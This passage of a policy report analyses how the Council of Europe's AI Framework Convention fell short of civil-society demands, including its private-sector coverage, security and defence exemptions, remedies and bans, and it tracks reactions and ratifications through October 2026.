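The adopted treaty meets neither demand in the 2024 open letter. Governments don't have to regulate companies as strictly as public authorities, and they can exempt national security. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether. The treaty comes somewhat closer to meeting the longer lists of demands from 2023, particularly on independent oversight within each country.

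The table compares the main demands with the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft, which still had rival versions of several articles, and with the official treaty text.

| Demand | December 2023 draft | Adopted treaty | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage of companies | Three options, one with fully equal treatment | Article 3(1): "apply" to public authorities, "address" risks from companies | No |
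| No blanket exemption for national security | Four options, from exemption to restriction | Article 3(2): exemption | No |
| No blanket exemption for defence | Exclusion | Article 3(4): exclusion | No |
| Bans or moratoriums where necessary | Article 16(3): duty to set up mechanisms for them | Article 16(4): duty to assess the need for them | In part |
| Public impact assessments and a public register | Article 16(2): some publication, "where appropriate" | Article 16(2): documentation, no duty to publish | In part |
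| Effective remedies | Article 14: much of the wording unsettled | Article 14: remedies within a state's existing obligations | In part |
| Independent oversight | Article 26: independent national bodies | Article 26: the same | Nationally |
| Rights instead of principles | Chapter III: principles | Chapter III: principles | No |

### How Article 3 works

Both demands in the open letter depended on Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope. The article begins by covering any activity in the life cycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

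Under Article 3(1)(a), each party "shall apply" the treaty to what public authorities, and private actors working on their behalf, do with AI. In the hiring example, the treaty would cover the woman whom the city council's software rejected.

For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the treaty's substantive obligations, to companies, or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time, and the article doesn't prohibit moving to the weaker option.

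The treaty's coverage of companies is a compromise between the opt-in model the United States wanted and the opt-out model the EU favoured. No government can ignore companies altogether, as it could have under an opt-in, but full coverage isn't the default.

If a supermarket chain had rejected the woman instead, a government that had chosen full application would need measures to give her enough information to contest the decision. A government that had chosen other measures might argue that guidance for employers was enough. The legal scholar Stoyanova notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the explanatory report allows administrative and even voluntary measures here, and does not necessarily require new legislation.

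The two options may differ less in practice than they appear to, and Stoyanova finds them hard to tell apart. A government that applies the whole treaty to companies still has the wide choice of measures that Article 1(2) gives every party.

The national security exemption in Article 3(2) is broader than any of the December options. The closest option covered AI used "to protect essential national security interests", and only "if" governments acted consistently with international law. The treaty drops the word "essential" and covers activities "related to the protection of" national security interests. It exempts them "with the understanding that" governments act consistently with international law, which reads more like an assumption than a condition.

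Another December option would have let governments restrict only particular provisions, where the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests. Governments dropped this option, which was close to the fallback the Conference of INGOs had proposed in September 2023.

The reference in Article 3(2) to human rights law and democratic institutions adds little, because governments are bound by their human rights obligations anyway. Governments could cite it to argue that the exemption is not a blanket one, but the protesters in the facial-recognition example would still have to rely on other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

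Article 3(4) goes further and excludes national defence from the treaty without mentioning human rights law. Article 3(2) says only that a government "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to its security services, so it may choose to do so, but it has no such choice for defence.

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, a public university could develop hiring software using invented CVs without the treaty applying, but a trial on real applicants would probably bring the project under the treaty.

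Article 33, a further limit that appeared only after December, allows a federal state to adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, as long as the treaty applies to the central government. This could matter in a country such as the United States, where state and local authorities run many public services. Article 34 forbids all other reservations, so a government can't join the treaty and opt out of parts of it, such as its rules on remedies.

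### What the observers got in part

The observers came closest to success on national oversight. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that monitors compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Governments had already written this into the December draft and left it unchanged. But these bodies oversee the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if a government relies on voluntary measures for companies, its oversight body may have little to enforce against them.

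The observers also wanted independent oversight at the Council of Europe, but they got much less. Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties made up of government representatives, so governments will review one another. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the treaty to public authorities and addressed private-sector risks. The conference can hold public hearings, but the treaty gives individuals no way to complain to it.

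The adopted wording on remedies resolved one of the observers' concerns. The December draft had left open whether Article 14 would cover "violations of human rights" or only "unlawful harm", the phrase the International Commission of Jurists had criticised in the zero draft. Governments chose "violations of human rights". The treaty also requires them to make it possible for people to complain to a competent authority and, where appropriate, to give those affected enough information to contest a decision.

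Article 14 requires a state to provide remedies only "to the extent" that its international obligations already require them, and only in ways consistent with its domestic legal system. European governments must already provide an effective remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The treaty may add less in countries with fewer such obligations, where the observers had hoped it would do more.

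The provision on bans became weaker after the December draft, which would have required governments to set up mechanisms for a ban or moratorium on uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under Article 16(4) of the treaty, a government must "assess the need" for one where "it considers" a use incompatible. A government could assess social scoring, decide against a ban and still comply. The treaty also omits the criteria for bans that the observers requested in July 2023.

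Article 16 requires governments to adopt measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, and these measures must include documentation. The December draft would also have required governments, where appropriate, to have information about this work published, but the final article doesn't mention publication. Neither version included the public register the observers wanted, so someone affected by a system may not be able to find out that an assessment exists.

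The observers' main defeat on their demand for rights instead of principles had come much earlier. According to Stoyanova, the zero draft gave people affected by AI specific rights, including the rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. These rights were missing from the consolidated working draft of July 2023, which the committee published three days after the observers' statement. Article 15 of the treaty requires governments to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with AI, but it doesn't mention human review.

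In a small gain on privacy, Article 11 now refers to "privacy rights" and not just to privacy. But the treaty only requires governments to implement its principles in a manner "appropriate" to their own legal systems, and it doesn't affirm that international human rights law takes precedence over national law.

The observers also failed to widen the definition of AI. Article 2 covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. That probably includes hiring software trained on past appointments, but it may not include a simple scoring formula written by a person, which the observers' definition would have covered.

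### Reactions to the finished draft

Some of the criticism came from within the EU's delegation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, had taken part in the talks alongside the Commission. On the first day of the last plenary, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". The EDPS argued that its provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently, and that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the ministers' instruction to write a cross-sector treaty.

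The EDPS was also "deeply concerned" that the draft contained no "red lines" (outright bans on certain uses of AI) and no criteria or examples to guide governments. The committee could have followed a Council of Europe precedent, the protocol to the biomedicine convention that bans human cloning. This precedent weakens the argument that a treaty of general principles cannot be combined with specific bans, although governments agreed the cloning ban in a separate text. Parties to the AI treaty could add bans this way later, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

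After the committee finalised the text in March 2024, CAIDP said in a statement that it was "disappointed" that the treaty did not "fully reach" AI in the private sector, where it thought AI had the greatest impact. It was also concerned about the exemptions for security and defence, but recognised "the significance of the outcome". CAIDP published the statement in its own name, not Caunes's. That month it had also joined ENNHRI's statement of concern in the committee.

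ECNL, which had initiated the open letter with CAIDP, was harsher. In *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, it criticised the treaty for letting governments exclude all AI systems that protect national security. It also objected that the treaty had no principle on preserving health and the environment. The December draft had contained an article on this, with the environment still in brackets, but governments dropped it. The adopted treaty mentions health only in its preamble, and the environment only in the preamble and in Article 19, on public consultation.

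CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg, later described the treaty more favourably, writing in 2025 that it "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems". This is a generous reading of Article 16(4), which leaves each government to decide whether such a need exists.

### PACE's amendments and Caunes's response

PACE could formally propose changes before the ministers adopted the treaty. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024), reported that the responsible committee had considered "the criticisms and proposals made by different stakeholders". PACE adopted its opinion on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

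The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) supported the observers' position on companies in its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). It regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and called the difference "a significant loophole". But none of PACE's eleven proposed amendments would have changed Article 3(1). Instead, PACE asked member states to declare that they would apply Chapters II to VI to companies, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would gradually persuade other countries.

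Several of the amendments would have restored provisions that governments had dropped or weakened since December. PACE wanted to replace the national security exemption with text very close to the December option that allowed only restrictions. It would have applied the same rule to defence and deleted Article 3(4). It also wanted to bring back the mechanisms for bans and the articles on whistleblowers and on health and the environment. Its new proposals included investigative powers for oversight bodies and a role for parliaments in reviewing the treaty.

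In her comment for CAIDP, Caunes welcomed the opinion and urged the ministers to follow it. If they had accepted every amendment, the observers would have got most of what they wanted on security and defence, but equal coverage of companies would still have depended on each government's declaration.

The ministers' deputies approved the draft on 30 April, according to Digital Watch, only twelve days after PACE's vote. None of PACE's eleven amendments is in the treaty's articles, though PACE had suggested that one of them, a reference to judicial review, could go in the explanatory report instead. Governments probably had little interest in the changes, since PACE could only advise them and any substantial amendment would have reopened a deal with the United States and other non-members.

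### Later assessments

Stoyanova's analysis gives some support to a more optimistic reading of the rule on companies. Council of Europe treaties normally bind states, and affect companies only through the duties they place on states. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, requires states to protect people from harm by private actors. On this reading, Article 3(1)(b) imposes a real obligation to regulate.

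PACE had used the same European case law to criticise the treaty, because it thought a weaker regime for companies went against those duties. The two positions are compatible. Article 3(1) bars governments from using their choice on private actors to limit their existing human rights obligations, so a European government that did almost nothing about companies could still face a case in Strasbourg. This safeguard is less useful in countries outside the European Convention, such as the United States.

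Stoyanova also argues that the lack of a "high-risk" category does not necessarily make the treaty weaker than the EU's AI Act. Under the act, a system used in a sensitive area can escape that category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The treaty's general obligations have no such exception. Even so, Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations reduced the concrete protection in the treaty, and that Article 4, its central provision on human rights, does little to specify what governments must do about AI.

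Hoxtell is more concerned with whether the treaty will work, and thinks its exemptions for security and most private-sector activity will probably limit its effectiveness. The word "exemptions" slightly overstates how free companies are, since governments still have to address the risks they create. But he also thinks the same compromises made the treaty more robust, because its flexible principles can adapt to new technology and more countries can join. The observers' preferred text would have protected people better in the countries that accepted it, but fewer countries might have done so.

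Hoxtell finds that the limits on participation by civil society and other non-state actors weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy. He has a similar concern about the governments involved, a fairly narrow group of like-minded states that did not include China. He sees more promise in the follow-up, where the Conference of the Parties could give outside groups a larger role. This would depend on its rules of procedure, which it must adopt within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

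### Signatures and declarations by late 2026

The treaty was still not in force on 23 October 2026. On that date, the Dutch government's database entry for it listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The EU had ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the twenty-first signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026).

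Under Article 30, the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. It would then take effect three to four months after the last one.

In 2022, the observers had worried about people in the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU. By October 2026, more than two years after the treaty's adoption, fifteen of those states had signed it but none had ratified it, so it did not yet bind any of them.

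Only three signatories had made a declaration on private actors. Norway chose to apply the treaty fully to private actors when it signed in September 2024. The EU also promised to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but through the AI Act, which already binds them. Hoxtell's interviewees had expected this, since EU officials knew during the talks that complying with the act would satisfy the treaty.

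Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", despite PACE's appeal to member states. According to Ukrainian News' *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI*, the treaty's principles will reach Ukrainian businesses indirectly, through state initiatives that help companies adopt them. Ukraine can switch to full application later.

The other 18 signatories don't have to declare their choice until they ratify. They include the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Israel, the governments that resisted equal coverage of companies during the negotiations.
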